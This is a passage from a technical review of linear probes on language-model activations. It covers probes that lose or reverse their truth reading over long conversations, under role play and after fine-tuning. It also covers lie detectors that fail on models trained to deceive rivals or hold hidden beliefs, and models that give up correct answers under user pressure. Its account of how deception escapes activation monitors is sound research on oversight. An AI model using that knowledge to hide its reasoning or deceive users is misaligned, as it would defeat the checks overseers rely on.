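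When the refitted probe also does worse late in a dialogue, the ceiling helps distinguish a damaged representation from less informative input. Garg trained small models to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for how precise the combined evidence was. When the studies became noisier, the probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's share of the gap between them rose from 78% to 82%. The data had become less informative, and the models extracted about the same share of what remained. The same could happen to a probe for a user's current preference if the user becomes vague. It is less of a concern for a fixed fact such as the capital of France, which does not become harder to determine over forty turns.

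### What a linear probe shows about linearity

A high refitted score can also wrongly suggest that the representation is linear. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that if a network produces enough varied features, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of its input, even when the features are random. In a simulation, they passed two hidden numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained network. About 100 output features were enough for a linear probe to recover both numbers almost perfectly.

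They also propose predicting the features from the hidden numbers. In a network trained to encode the numbers, with a penalty on large weights, the numbers explained 99% of the variation in the features. In the random network they explained only about 20%, although the forward probe did equally well on both. Most of the random network's activity varied in curved patterns that the probe did not use.

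The backward test is too strict for a truth probe. A language model's activations also encode the topic, the grammar and much else, so truth would explain little of their variation even if the model stored it along a straight line. Kutluozen and colleagues' other proposal, to train a probe under one condition and test it under another, is more useful here. They did this with two visual styles. The two cells in which a probe is trained on early text and tested on late text, or the reverse, do the same for a dialogue. A refitted probe that also works on early text, and on subjects missing from its training data, is much better evidence of a stable direction than one that works only on text like its training data.

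### Fixed and refitted probes after further training

Most direct comparisons of fixed and refitted probes concern models that have changed through training, not conversations that have grown longer. They are useful for showing how differently such comparisons can turn out. The recovered share of the loss is

(refitted − fixed) / (original − fixed)

with the refitted and fixed probes both tested after the change.

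*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests, private information and two other targets on two models. Compressing the models' weights hardly affected the fixed probes, but 43% to 54% of them lost at least 0.05 AUROC after fine-tuning. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss. The classes had evidently stayed separable, but the old probes no longer separated them well.

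Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a less complete recovery. Their probe identifies which item in a prompt goes with a given name. While a model was being trained on programming tasks, the fixed probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and that of a probe refitted at each step fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered 52% of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing the recovered part to rotation and the rest to lost information, because the information could instead have become harder for a linear probe to extract. In another analysis of the same kind of training, they found no clear trend in a refitted probe's accuracy, so the size of the remaining loss is uncertain.

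### Realignment without labels

Refitting needs labels, and the labels are what allow a new probe to learn a task from the text. Affine realignment avoids this by translating the new activations back into the old coordinates. A researcher runs the same texts through the old and the new model, records the paired activations *h* and *h*′, and finds the matrix *A* and vector *c* that minimize

Σ ‖*A h*′ + *c* − *h*‖²

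The old probe then scores the translated activation:

*w* · (*A h*′ + *c*) + *b* = (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *h*′ + (*w* · *c* + *b*)

The right-hand side is a probe on the new activations with a new direction and offset, although the fitting used no labels. If this probe works, whatever the old one measured is still present in linear form. That includes any textual clue the old probe relied on, so realignment does not fix a probe that measured the wrong thing from the start.

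Dingeto applied this to small models during further training. Within 1,500 steps, fixed probes fell almost to chance. Realignment restored them fully in all nine cases, so no information had been lost. A pure rotation, which preserves every length and angle, recovered only about half of the drop in performance. Full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along roughly 16 to 64 directions.

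Duan got similar results with larger models. Realignment succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, where success meant recovering at least half the lost AUROC or ending above 0.70. That criterion was lenient, but recovery was close to complete for the probes that had degraded most. Probes for private information regained about 92% to 102% of their loss. The improvement depended on matching each text with itself, since the probes got worse when Duan shuffled the pairs so that the map matched activations from different texts.

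### Why turns are harder to pair than model versions

Neither Duan nor Dingeto paired activations across the turns of a conversation, but the method seems easy to adapt to dialogue. A researcher could run the model on "Paris is the capital of France" alone and again after the forty turns about feelings, repeat this for thousands of other statements, and fit a map from the late activations to the early ones.

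But pairing activations from two turns differs from pairing activations from two versions of a model. Two versions process the same text with different weights, so it is reasonable to use a map that undoes the difference. Across turns, the weights stay the same and the text before the statement changes. That text may justifiably change how the model encodes the statement, and a map that undoes this change may remove what the researcher wants to detect. If the pairs included the feelings question, the map would learn to send the late activation of "No" to the early one. The probe would then score "No" as true again, whatever had happened in the model.

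The researcher therefore has to fit the map on statements unrelated to the conversation before applying it to the feelings question. If the refitted probe puts "No" back on the true side, the old readout had probably become invalid. If it still puts "No" on the false side but scores new statements about capital cities correctly, a topic-specific change is more likely, though the probe may still be tracking the answer that fits the role.

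Even a map fitted on unrelated statements can hide a reversal. In the opposite-day game, Lampinen and colleagues' first factuality probe reversed on generic facts as well. A map fitted on pairs from that game would cancel the reversal, and the realigned probe would show no change. The researcher should therefore also report the fixed probe's scores before realignment.

The map may also fail to carry over to other conversations. One map can work for every text after a model update, at least approximately, but the change in the activations after forty turns may depend on what those turns contain, so each conversation could need its own map. With 4,096 coordinates, *A* has almost 17 million entries, far more than a few thousand pairs can determine without strong constraints. Restricting the map to a few dozen directions, as Dingeto's result suggests, would make it easier to fit, provided that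 a conversation changes the activations in as few directions as further training did.

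## Whether the probe read truth or the answer the role calls for

Refitting and realignment help only if we know what the fixed probe measured at turn 1. In the feelings conversation, "No" is the correct answer by the researcher's label, and it is also the answer people expect from a chatbot. If truth and the expected answer coincide in every training example, the probe is confounded, and we cannot tell from the labels which of the two it learned. Suppose it learned the expected answer, and by turn 40 the conversation has given the model a role that calls for "Yes". The score for "No" then falls. This correctly reflects a change in the expected answer but is not evidence about truth.

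A probe also gives an invalid readout if it measured truth at first but the direction representing truth later rotated. Labelled examples from late in the dialogue can fix this probe. A probe that confounds truth with the expected answer instead needs examples in which the two disagree, and these may come from any turn.

### Allies and rivals

Jayabahu built a game that separates the truth from the answer the role calls for. In each trial, the system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt reassigns the letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit. Some models learned the game through rewards, and others only received instructions. The probe reads the last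 token of the prompt, just before the answer.

Write *t* for the true bit and *a* for the answer the game prescribes, each coded as +1 or −1. With an ally *a* = *t*, and with a rival *a* = −*t*. Suppose the activation carries both signals and the probe's score is α*t* + β*a*. The score then equals

(α + β)*t* with an ally, and (α − β)*t* with a rival.

A probe passes on ally trials as long as α + β is positive, so one that reads truth alone, the prescribed answer alone or a blend of the two can pass equally well. On rival trials, the order reverses whenever β is larger than α. More ally data would not help, because the truth labels and the prescribed-answer labels are identical on those trials, and fitting to either set gives the same probe. The two sets of labels are opposite on rival trials, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1 there.

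The table shows final-layer AUROCs for truth on rival trials.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies only | Probe fitted on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
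| Mistral 7B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Across all ten configurations, eight of the ally-fitted probes inverted, with AUROCs from 0.000 to 0.165. In a simpler version of the game, where the model answered with the digit itself, all 21 reward-trained runs across seven models gave an AUROC of 0.000. In that version, the probe might just have read the digit the model was about to produce.

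The two exceptions gave every rival the same value, which is false about half the time, instead of learning to invert the bit. Since this did not require the model to compute the opposite of the bit, its activations may have carried little of the prescribed answer. That would explain why the probe still ranked the trials mostly by truth, though Jayabahu did not test this.

The inversion also depended on the layer. In the first Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe read truth correctly through the middle of the network, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. A researcher who looked only at the final layer could easily conclude that the model had hidden the truth, even though the same kind of probe still found it in earlier layers.

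### What truth-labelled rival trials restore

Adding rival trials labelled with the true bit brought the AUROC to 1.000 in all ten configurations. This also roughly doubled the training set, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples, so the extra data may account for part of the improvement. But the result shows that the true bit remained linearly recoverable. A linear probe could not have computed it from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone, because truth is their product.

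The added trials rule out a probe that reads only the prescribed answer, but more than one direction still fits them. They require α in the formula to be larger than β in absolute value. Both *t* and 2*t* + *a*, the blend from the earlier two-signal example, meet this condition, and the blend can still reverse when the role signal grows.

The probe may also have read a copy of the input rather than truth, since the prompt states the bit and the probe could read it by layer 4. Jayabahu therefore made a version in which the model has to compare two quantities to find the bit. In an instructed Gemma model, a new probe performed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But in a reward-trained Gemma, a direction fitted on stated bits and applied unchanged to inferred bits had an AUROC as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Training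 on examples where truth and the prescribed answer conflict evidently doesn't prevent a probe from reversing on another task. The model deceived only 23.5% of rivals in this version, so the prescribed answer may not be the reason for this reversal.

Refitting a probe can introduce a reversal. Jayabahu varied the wording of the instruction to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each of 14 wordings. On rival trials, the AUROCs of these refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while those of a single fixed probe, fitted on ally trials under a reference wording, ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For the wording with the largest gap between the two, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials.

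### Characters with outdated beliefs

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026) uses historical characters to separate truth from the expected answer. It compares two kinds of false claim. The character would have accepted the era-believed claims (for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light) and rejected the era-false claims (such as that the Sun orbits the Earth). The researchers wrote 120 of each for 15 characters. They fitted a probe on plain true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data, then gave the model a character and applied the probe to the claims.

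They did this with a system prompt, with up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, and by fine-tuning on 300 replies in character. Character training, a more intensive method, also teaches the model a written description of the character's outlook. For contrast, they included emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. They tested the misaligned models on other claims, including denials of historical atrocities.

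These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The gap is the change in the average score of era-believed claims minus the change in the average score of era-false claims.

| Method | Answers that adopt the identity | Gap at layer 56 | Claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 100% | 0.86 | – |
| 32 biographical examples | 50.4% | 0.46 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 98.4% | 0.93 | 14.2% |
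| Character training | – | 0.56 | 62.3% |
| Emergent misalignment | – | – | 56% |

The gap can be positive without the probe having come to score the character's beliefs as true. At layer 30, scores fell for both true and false claims, but they fell least for era-believed claims. Under a system prompt, era-believed claims lost 0.91, compared with 1.88 for era-false claims. On a calibrated scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning raised the score of era-believed claims by only 0.05, to 0.43, while claims that were true both then and now scored 0.86. Emergent misalignment raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

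The researchers conclude that prompting, examples and fine-tuning change what a model says far more than what it represents as true. The fine-tuned models' behaviour fits this. When a user objected that many experts disagree, they usually withdrew the claim, often while staying in character.

The case for a separate, deeper change under emergent misalignment is less secure. The misaligned models also defended ordinary factual falsehoods at high rates, even though the probe scores of those falsehoods had hardly moved. The size of the turn in the truth direction doesn't track how far the model has adopted the claims, although the researchers treat the turn as further evidence of a changed worldview. At layer 56, the direction turned by about 55° under emergent misalignment but by about 66° under character training, which they consider a weaker change.

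Because the probe was built from plain text, the researchers checked whether it still worked on statements in a chat format. It ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen3 8B. They expected at most about 0.98. They conclude that the format changed the offset but not the direction, so they report differences between scores instead of raw scores.

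This is nearly right for Qwen but too strong for Llama, because a change of offset alone would have left the AUROC at 0.98. By the bell-curve formula, a fall from 0.98 to 0.92 means the margin shrank by almost a third relative to the spread. In the chat format, the probe was at chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, yet the breakdown by category comes from layer 30. The check also used neutral prompts, so it cannot show that the direction still measured truth once the model was playing a character.

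To test whether the probe only tracked what the character would endorse, the researchers trained another probe to separate era-believed from era-false claims. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. The two probes are therefore unlikely to be the same, but this doesn't fully separate truth from what the character would endorse, because the probes' scores can still be correlated if the activations vary along both directions together.

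### One probe that survived the personas

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) tests earlier probes on answers that models themselves generated while playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters. Most of the probes scored well when the false answers followed a character prompt and the true ones followed a neutral prompt. When both answers followed the same character prompt in Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" dropped from 0.901 to 0.328.

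They also built a test of whether the probes track obedience. For example, the prompt tells the model to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer appears in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception scored below chance on two of the four other tests. A probe trained on plain statements, like Marks and Tegmark's, scored 0.070. This is direct evidence that truth probes can depend heavily on whether an answer does what the prompt asks.

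The researchers then trained their own probe on true and false statements, their negations, and yes/no questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising because the training data contained the same kind of conflict, and its result on the characters is more informative. When the true and false answers followed the same character prompt, the probe scored 0.976 in Llama and at least 0.900 in two Gemma models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that Lampinen and colleagues used. So in that Gemma 3 model, a linear direction can still rank true answers above false ones while the model plays a character who would deny the true ones.

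### Why the results differ

A role barely moved the truth scores in one study and reversed them in another. The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the scores, so the findings may not conflict.

| Study | Source of the role | Training data of the probe | Reading position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Long conversation | Yes/no questions, alone and on opposite day | The word "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | Order reverses on the topic |
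| Jayabahu | One prompt naming an ally or a rival | Ally trials only | Last token before the answer | Order usually reverses in late layers |
| *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* | System prompt, examples or training | Plain statements | End of a statement in the user's turn | Small change in favour of the character's beliefs |
| *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, new probe | System prompt | Statements, negations and forced wrong answers | End of the model's turn | Order holds |

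One obvious difference is who makes the statement. When a user tells a model playing Darwin that the aether transmits light, the sentence is not the model's answer, so a probe that tracks expected answers has less to detect. The researchers report that placing the statements in the model's own turn did not significantly change their results, which makes the speaker a weaker explanation. The depth of the role may matter more, since a system prompt names a character in a few lines, while in the chakras conversation the assistant argues for its claims over many turns.

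Training data can't explain everything either. Both training sets included questions with forced wrong answers, yet the probe from Lampinen and colleagues reversed while the one from the stress-testing paper held. The second training set was more varied, with negations and several topics, so it may have isolated truth better. Or the long conversation may have changed something that a short character prompt does not. Applying the more robust probe to the chakras conversation in Gemma 3 would help decide between these explanations, and the stress-testing paper lists long conversations as future work.

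### Expected answer, role or belief

On the expected-answer reading, Gemma still encoded the correct verdict about chakras, but the probe tracked the answer Gemma's character would give. In Jayabahu's game, a probe reversed while the truth remained perfectly recoverable, and the obedience test shows that many truth probes can track the expected answer instead of the truth. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples make this reading less likely but don't exclude it, because they come from a single game, and Jayabahu's direction reversed on a second task despite similar training. The reading still lacks a probe that recovers the correct verdicts about chakras from the late activations.

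Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation, in which the representation itself adapts to the character. This best explains why the scores swung with each speaker in the argument. It also fits the reversal in Gemma, which was present from the first layers at which factuality could be decoded, whereas Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes still read truth in the middle of the network. The comparison is imperfect because one probe reads before the answer and the other reads on it. The probe that kept its order under the flat-earther and the medieval physician is a difficulty for this explanation, because it shows that role play alone evidently need not reverse every factuality direction.

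A change of belief is the hardest reading to establish, but some evidence supports it. The chakras conversation changed Gemma's answers on its topic but hardly any on generic facts, and the scores on the topic stayed reversed even after the assistant had criticized its own replies. A model that took the conversation as evidence would behave in much the same way. In the argument about consciousness, the swings in score between speakers count strongly against a change of belief, but that script made the model change sides, whereas the chakras conversation stayed on one side throughout.

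A probe trained on other topics, with truth labels and many different roles, could test whether the original probe read the answer the role calls for. If the new probe ranked the correct chakra answers higher late in the conversation, the model would still represent the factual verdict. If it didn't, the next step would be to end the role and ask again. The old verdict should return promptly if the model was playing a role, whereas a changed belief should persist, even in tasks that don't involve the character.

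### What would make a direction a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a model could have beliefs even though its training only rewards predicting text. Tracking truth may be useful for prediction, just as humans came to track some truths though evolution selected them for reproduction. Whether a model does track truth must be tested by experiment, and a probe's accuracy is not enough to show it, because the probe may have found something that merely accompanies truth. Their probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% on negated versions of such facts. After they added negated statements about companies to the probes' training data, accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53% to 60%.

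Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore ask for more. On their account, the model must internally mark a claim as true or false and use that mark in working out what to write. They set four requirements, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy, so that the marks are mostly right where we would expect the model to know
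- coherence, so that a claim and its negation, for instance, don't both count as true
- uniformity, so that the same representation works across subjects
- use, so that the marks help determine the output.

None of the directions in these studies meets all four. Jayabahu's mixed-fitted direction was perfectly accurate in its own game but failed on inferred bits, and adding it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Late in a conversation, Lampinen and colleagues' direction is accurate on generic facts but inaccurate on the conversation's topic, and they did not test whether the model uses it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a similar gap for lie detectors. Probes that worked on models told to lie did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The researchers had verified those beliefs in the models' written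 reasoning. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

A defender of the role-play view could reply that the four requirements don't establish whose belief a direction represents. While a model plays a believer in chakras, it might mark claims as true or false by the character's standards, keep those marks coherent and use them in every answer. Only their inaccuracy would then count against calling them beliefs, and people have inaccurate beliefs too. Requiring the marks to stay the same in every role would exclude this case by definition.

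Herrmann and Levinstein could answer by emphasizing the requirement of use. If the model still relies on ordinary medicine when a task depends on it, such as choosing a treatment for an infection, its marks about chakras affect little beyond the performance. The fine-tuned historical characters reasoned consistently from their era's false beliefs in 34.5% of such tests, and the misaligned models from theirs in 82%. This answer seems right but incomplete to me, because a character could hold a belief firmly enough to apply it everywhere. The requirements would then give no way to tell the character's belief from the model's.

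For monitoring, the stress-testing researchers avoid the problem by counting a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently answers as the default assistant, whatever character it is playing. By that standard, a probe that scores "chakras are real" as true at turn 40 has missed a falsehood, whether the probe followed the role or the model's representation of the claim changed.

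## When the answer changes and the stored information does not

In the purely behavioural case, the model answers "Yes" at turn 40 of the feelings conversation while a validated probe still classifies "No" as true. A validated probe is one that still works on unrelated statements after the same forty turns and doesn't merely follow the answer the role calls for. The same failure can occur with newer information, as when a user gives a new address at turn 20 and the model gives the old one at turn 40, even though a probe can still recover the new one.

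Evidence that a model stores the right answer but gives a wrong one has to come from individual questions that the probe gets right and the model gets wrong. If a probe is right on 80% of questions and the model on 60%, the probe may still be wrong on many questions that the model gets right.

### Measuring the answer on its own

A one-word answer is a coarse measurement. If the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No" and the probability of "No" falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the answer flips, although the log-odds of "No" move only from 0.2 to −0.2. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the answer stays the same, although the log-odds drop from 4.6 to 0.4. A researcher who records only the word would notice the first change but miss the second, which is much larger.

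Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested models on 240 short moral stories. They replayed each story's question, the model's own answer and one further line from the user, then compared the model's new answer with the one it gave when they deleted that line. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the models changed their answers about 40 percentage points more often on stories where their own repeated answers had been split than on stories they had always judged the same way. If a model's repeated answers to a question are already split, a changed answer may need very little change inside the model.

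The response format matters too. Huang and Zhang collected free answers, yes/no answers and lettered choices. When the user stated an opinion, the formats largely agreed on which models were easiest to move, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.93. When the user disputed the answer without offering another, the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.63. In the yes/no format, pressure also shifted the models towards the word "no". To detect such a bias, Huang and Zhang asked each question in two opposite ways and computed

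β = P(yes | "wrong?") + P(yes | "acceptable?") − 1

which is 0 for a model that says "yes" to exactly one of the two. In the feelings example, the second question could be "Do you lack feelings?" A model that answers "Yes" to both has become more agreeable, and its verdict on feelings may not have changed at all.

The order of the options can have a similar effect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. One model called 89% of short chat messages AI-written when the options came in one order and 0% when they came in the other. Laubrock therefore averaged the log-odds over both orders. The statistical comparisons also exclude any condition where the model gave the two answer words less than 30% of its total probability.

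Multiple-choice questions can also hide what kind of mistake a model makes. On a test of changing user preferences, Guo and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 69.3% of the time in free answers and 70.9% in multiple choice. But outdated preferences accounted for 82.1% of its errors in free answers and only 29.4% in multiple choice. Another model labelled most of the free answers, but even if 20 of its labels were wrong, the 82.1% figure would still be at least 73.8%.

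### Outdated answers with the current value still readable

Guo and colleagues began with a simple test in which a list of lines assigns numbers to variables and reassigns one of them several times. The model has to give that variable's latest value. The Qwen model's accuracy depended on both the number of earlier values and the length of the list:

| Earlier values of the variable | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
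|---|---|---|---|
| None | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 2 | 91% | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | 51% | 45% | 38% |

Length alone did not reduce accuracy, but it increased interference from earlier values. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. GPT-4o made the same kind of error with 64 earlier values in 320 lines, but answered every list of that length correctly when no variable had been reassigned. Newer reasoning models handle simple updates well. In a harder version with 256 earlier values, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 prompts correctly.

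The probe results come from 1,200 dialogues about meals, music and ways of learning. Qwen gave the current preference in 471 of them and an outdated one in 589. The probe read the final-layer activation at the position where the answer begins, and Guo and colleagues tested it only on dialogues it had not been trained on. Even when the answer was outdated, the probe gave the current preference an average probability of about 85% for Qwen and 82% for Llama, far more than with shuffled labels.

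Beating the shuffled-label baseline is weak evidence here, because a probe that detected every value the user had given for the preference, but not their order, would also beat it. The dialogues contained one, two, three, four or six outdated values in equal numbers, so such a probe would give the current value about 29% of the time on average. The real probe did far better, so the activation must carry information that distinguishes the latest update from earlier ones.

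The answer and the stored information are still not fully separate. After allowing for prompt length, the probe assigned the current value a probability 7.5 percentage points lower on Qwen's outdated answers than on its correct ones, and 7.3 points lower for Llama. The averages could also combine two kinds of error. The mean would be much the same if the probe assigned the current value a probability of 100% in 85% of the errors and 0% in the other 15%, but the second group would not be a purely behavioural failure.

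The information clearly weakened in a much smaller model, Pythia with 160 million parameters. Guo and colleagues cut each conversation off at several points and asked the same question each time. Across 121 failures, the probe's average probability for the current value fell from 0.81 just after the update to 0.35 at the end, compared with up to about 0.22 for shuffled labels. In 82 of these cases, the model favoured the outdated value only after the later text. In Pythia's failures, therefore, the probe can recover less information, and the model also chooses wrongly among the values that remain.

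### Was the old answer really outdated?

In half of the 1,200 dialogues, the user later says they are "still thinking about" an earlier choice when comparing options. Guo and colleagues count this as a reminder and not an update, but a reader could take it as a change of mind. Qwen gave 507 of its 589 outdated answers in these dialogues. When the researchers reworded the remark to say that the earlier choice was no longer current, Qwen's rate of outdated answers in these dialogues fell from about 85% to 25.5%, and GPT-4o's fell from 19% to zero.

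The researchers did not repeat the probe measurements on the reworded dialogues. The published probabilities therefore come largely from cases in which Qwen may have interpreted the remark differently than the researchers did. In those cases, the probe could still decode the latest explicit update, but Qwen's answer did not match it. It is less certain that Qwen failed to use information it had represented as current.

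A quarter of the answers were still outdated after the rewording, so the effect does not depend entirely on that remark. As independent support, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model picked the wrong one of several competing values, a probe on its final layer identified the correct one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

Models may fail to give the current value for different reasons. When Qwen failed, the share of its attention going to outdated values was 19.4 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly. In Llama the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, although the probe worked about as well. Guo and colleagues also replaced components and steered activations, which tests the cause more directly.

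Without a probe, wrong answers can't show whether the model has the correct information stored. In another of their tests, GPT-5.6 Sol read a log of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, then correctly named the item in a given slot in 9 of 40 cases. It was right in all 40 when the prompt stated the final contents. In the other 31 cases, the model may have worked out the final contents from the log and failed to use them, or it may never have worked them out.

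### Four confidence signals in one conversation

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) took four measurements on the same short conversations, in which a model answered a trivia question, the user replied, and the model answered again. Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is. Likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. The frozen probe, fitted only on first answers, uses activations averaged over an answer's tokens to predict whether the answer is correct. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

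The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the persuasion condition, the user disagrees and names a wrong answer.

| Signal | Average change after a request to answer again | Average change after persuasion | AUROC, first answer | AUROC after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Likelihood | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
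| Frozen probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | +0.007 | −0.258 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

P(True) ranked the answers as well after persuasion as before, and on the 30 answers that persuasion turned from right to wrong, it fell by an average of 0.845. The model gave the user's wrong answer and then, when asked about it, rated it as very probably false. Persuasion therefore seems to have changed the model's behaviour, which can be detected without a probe, rather than damaged its information about which answers were correct. A researcher with only the frozen probe might conclude that this information had been damaged.

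Disagreement alone doesn't explain the fall in P(True), because P(True) rose by 0.148 when the user supplied the correct answer and the model switched to it.

The probe's lower AUROC is hard to interpret because Tran did not supply the answers, so the probe scores different words whenever the model changes its answer. Scoring both the original answer and the user's answer after the same conversation would show whether the probe still scored the correct one higher.

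Tran argues that in this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, not the truth. On questions the probe was not trained on, its score rose by 0.32 on average when the model repeated a wrong answer. But a general upward shift in scores at the second turn could produce much of that rise. Correct answers would not show such a shift clearly, because their scores were often already near the maximum of 1. The result held in a Llama model but not consistently in four others, so it doesn't support a general account of what truth probes measure.

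The answers themselves changed easily. The Qwen model got 119 of the 200 questions right at first. It lost 5 of these when asked to answer again, 30 under persuasion and 77 when the user stated a wrong answer. Tran concludes that answers follow the answer string the user supplies, and almost never change when the user only agrees, disagrees or asks again. That is right for corrections but not for disagreement, because the model also lost 71 correct answers when the user said "I think that's wrong" without offering an alternative.

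### Text positions and the answer position

The information can seem to survive or disappear depending on where a researcher reads the activations. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which have had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The comparison is between sets of weights, not turns of a conversation, but it shows how information about a text can stay the same while the route from that information to the answer changes.

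Laubrock measured performance as *d*′, which under the bell-curve formula is the margin divided by the standard deviation. Over the words of the text, a probe fitted on one version of a model worked almost as well on the other, with an average loss of at most 0.15. At the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the average loss in the upper third of the layers was 0.7 to 1.9 for judgments of authorship. Many of the probes over the text were already at the maximum score and could hardly show a loss, but the loss was also small for the short chat messages, where the probes were below the maximum. However, swapping activations between versions revealed some changes over the text in the lower layers of certain models.

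For statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the probes appeared to recover far more information than the base models' answers showed. These are the *d*′ values before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The maximum is 4.54.

| Model | Probe fitted on negated statements, before | Probe fitted on plain statements, before and after | Model's answers, before and after |
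|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | −1.28, then 0.69 | 0.80, then 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −1.43, then 3.05 | −0.88, then 4.54 |

The probe's perfect score does not establish Laubrock's conclusion that the base models had combined each fact with the negation but did not use the result in their answers. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city and the country do not belong together. A probe can therefore score perfectly by detecting whether they belong together and reversing the sign, even if the model has ignored the negation. The probe fitted on plain statements ranked the negated ones backwards in both base models, as it would if the models had ignored the negation. Fitting a single probe on plain and negated statements together would show whether the models had combined the fact with the negation. Without that test, the models may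 have answered wrongly because they never combined the two.

Any information about feelings in the activations over turn 1 is still there at turn 40, but how much of it reaches the new answer can differ. A probe applied only at the word "No" might miss information that is still present in the activations over the question. A researcher could fit and validate separate probes at the two positions, but if only the question probe succeeded, that would not explain why the information failed to reach the answer.

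### An earlier account of disagreement

Researchers noticed gaps between probes and answers well before they studied long conversations. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the two in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions and factual claims. Some earlier work had likened such gaps to lying. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

- confabulation, where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure
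- "deception", where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right
- heterogeneity, where the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.

They kept "deception" in quotation marks because they made no claim about intentions. Confident contradictions were rare except on one dataset, CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was uncertain. Averaging the probe's and the model's probabilities beat using the probe alone in four of six cases, so the models' answers contained some information that the probes lacked.

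Their categories are still useful when an answer changes, because the change is clearly behavioural only if the probe and the model disagree and both are confident. Guo and colleagues' probe was confident on average when Qwen gave an outdated preference, but that average doesn't measure how confident Qwen was in each of those answers.

Part of any gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's answers may also come from training the probe on the task. Liu and colleagues trained their probes on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kind of examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets. The probe for current preferences had a similar advantage, because it was trained on dialogues with the same design as the test dialogues and so learned which of several values counted as current.

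### Information the model never consults

A probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. If the model never uses that information, even when it answers correctly, then detecting it when the model answers incorrectly explains nothing about the error.

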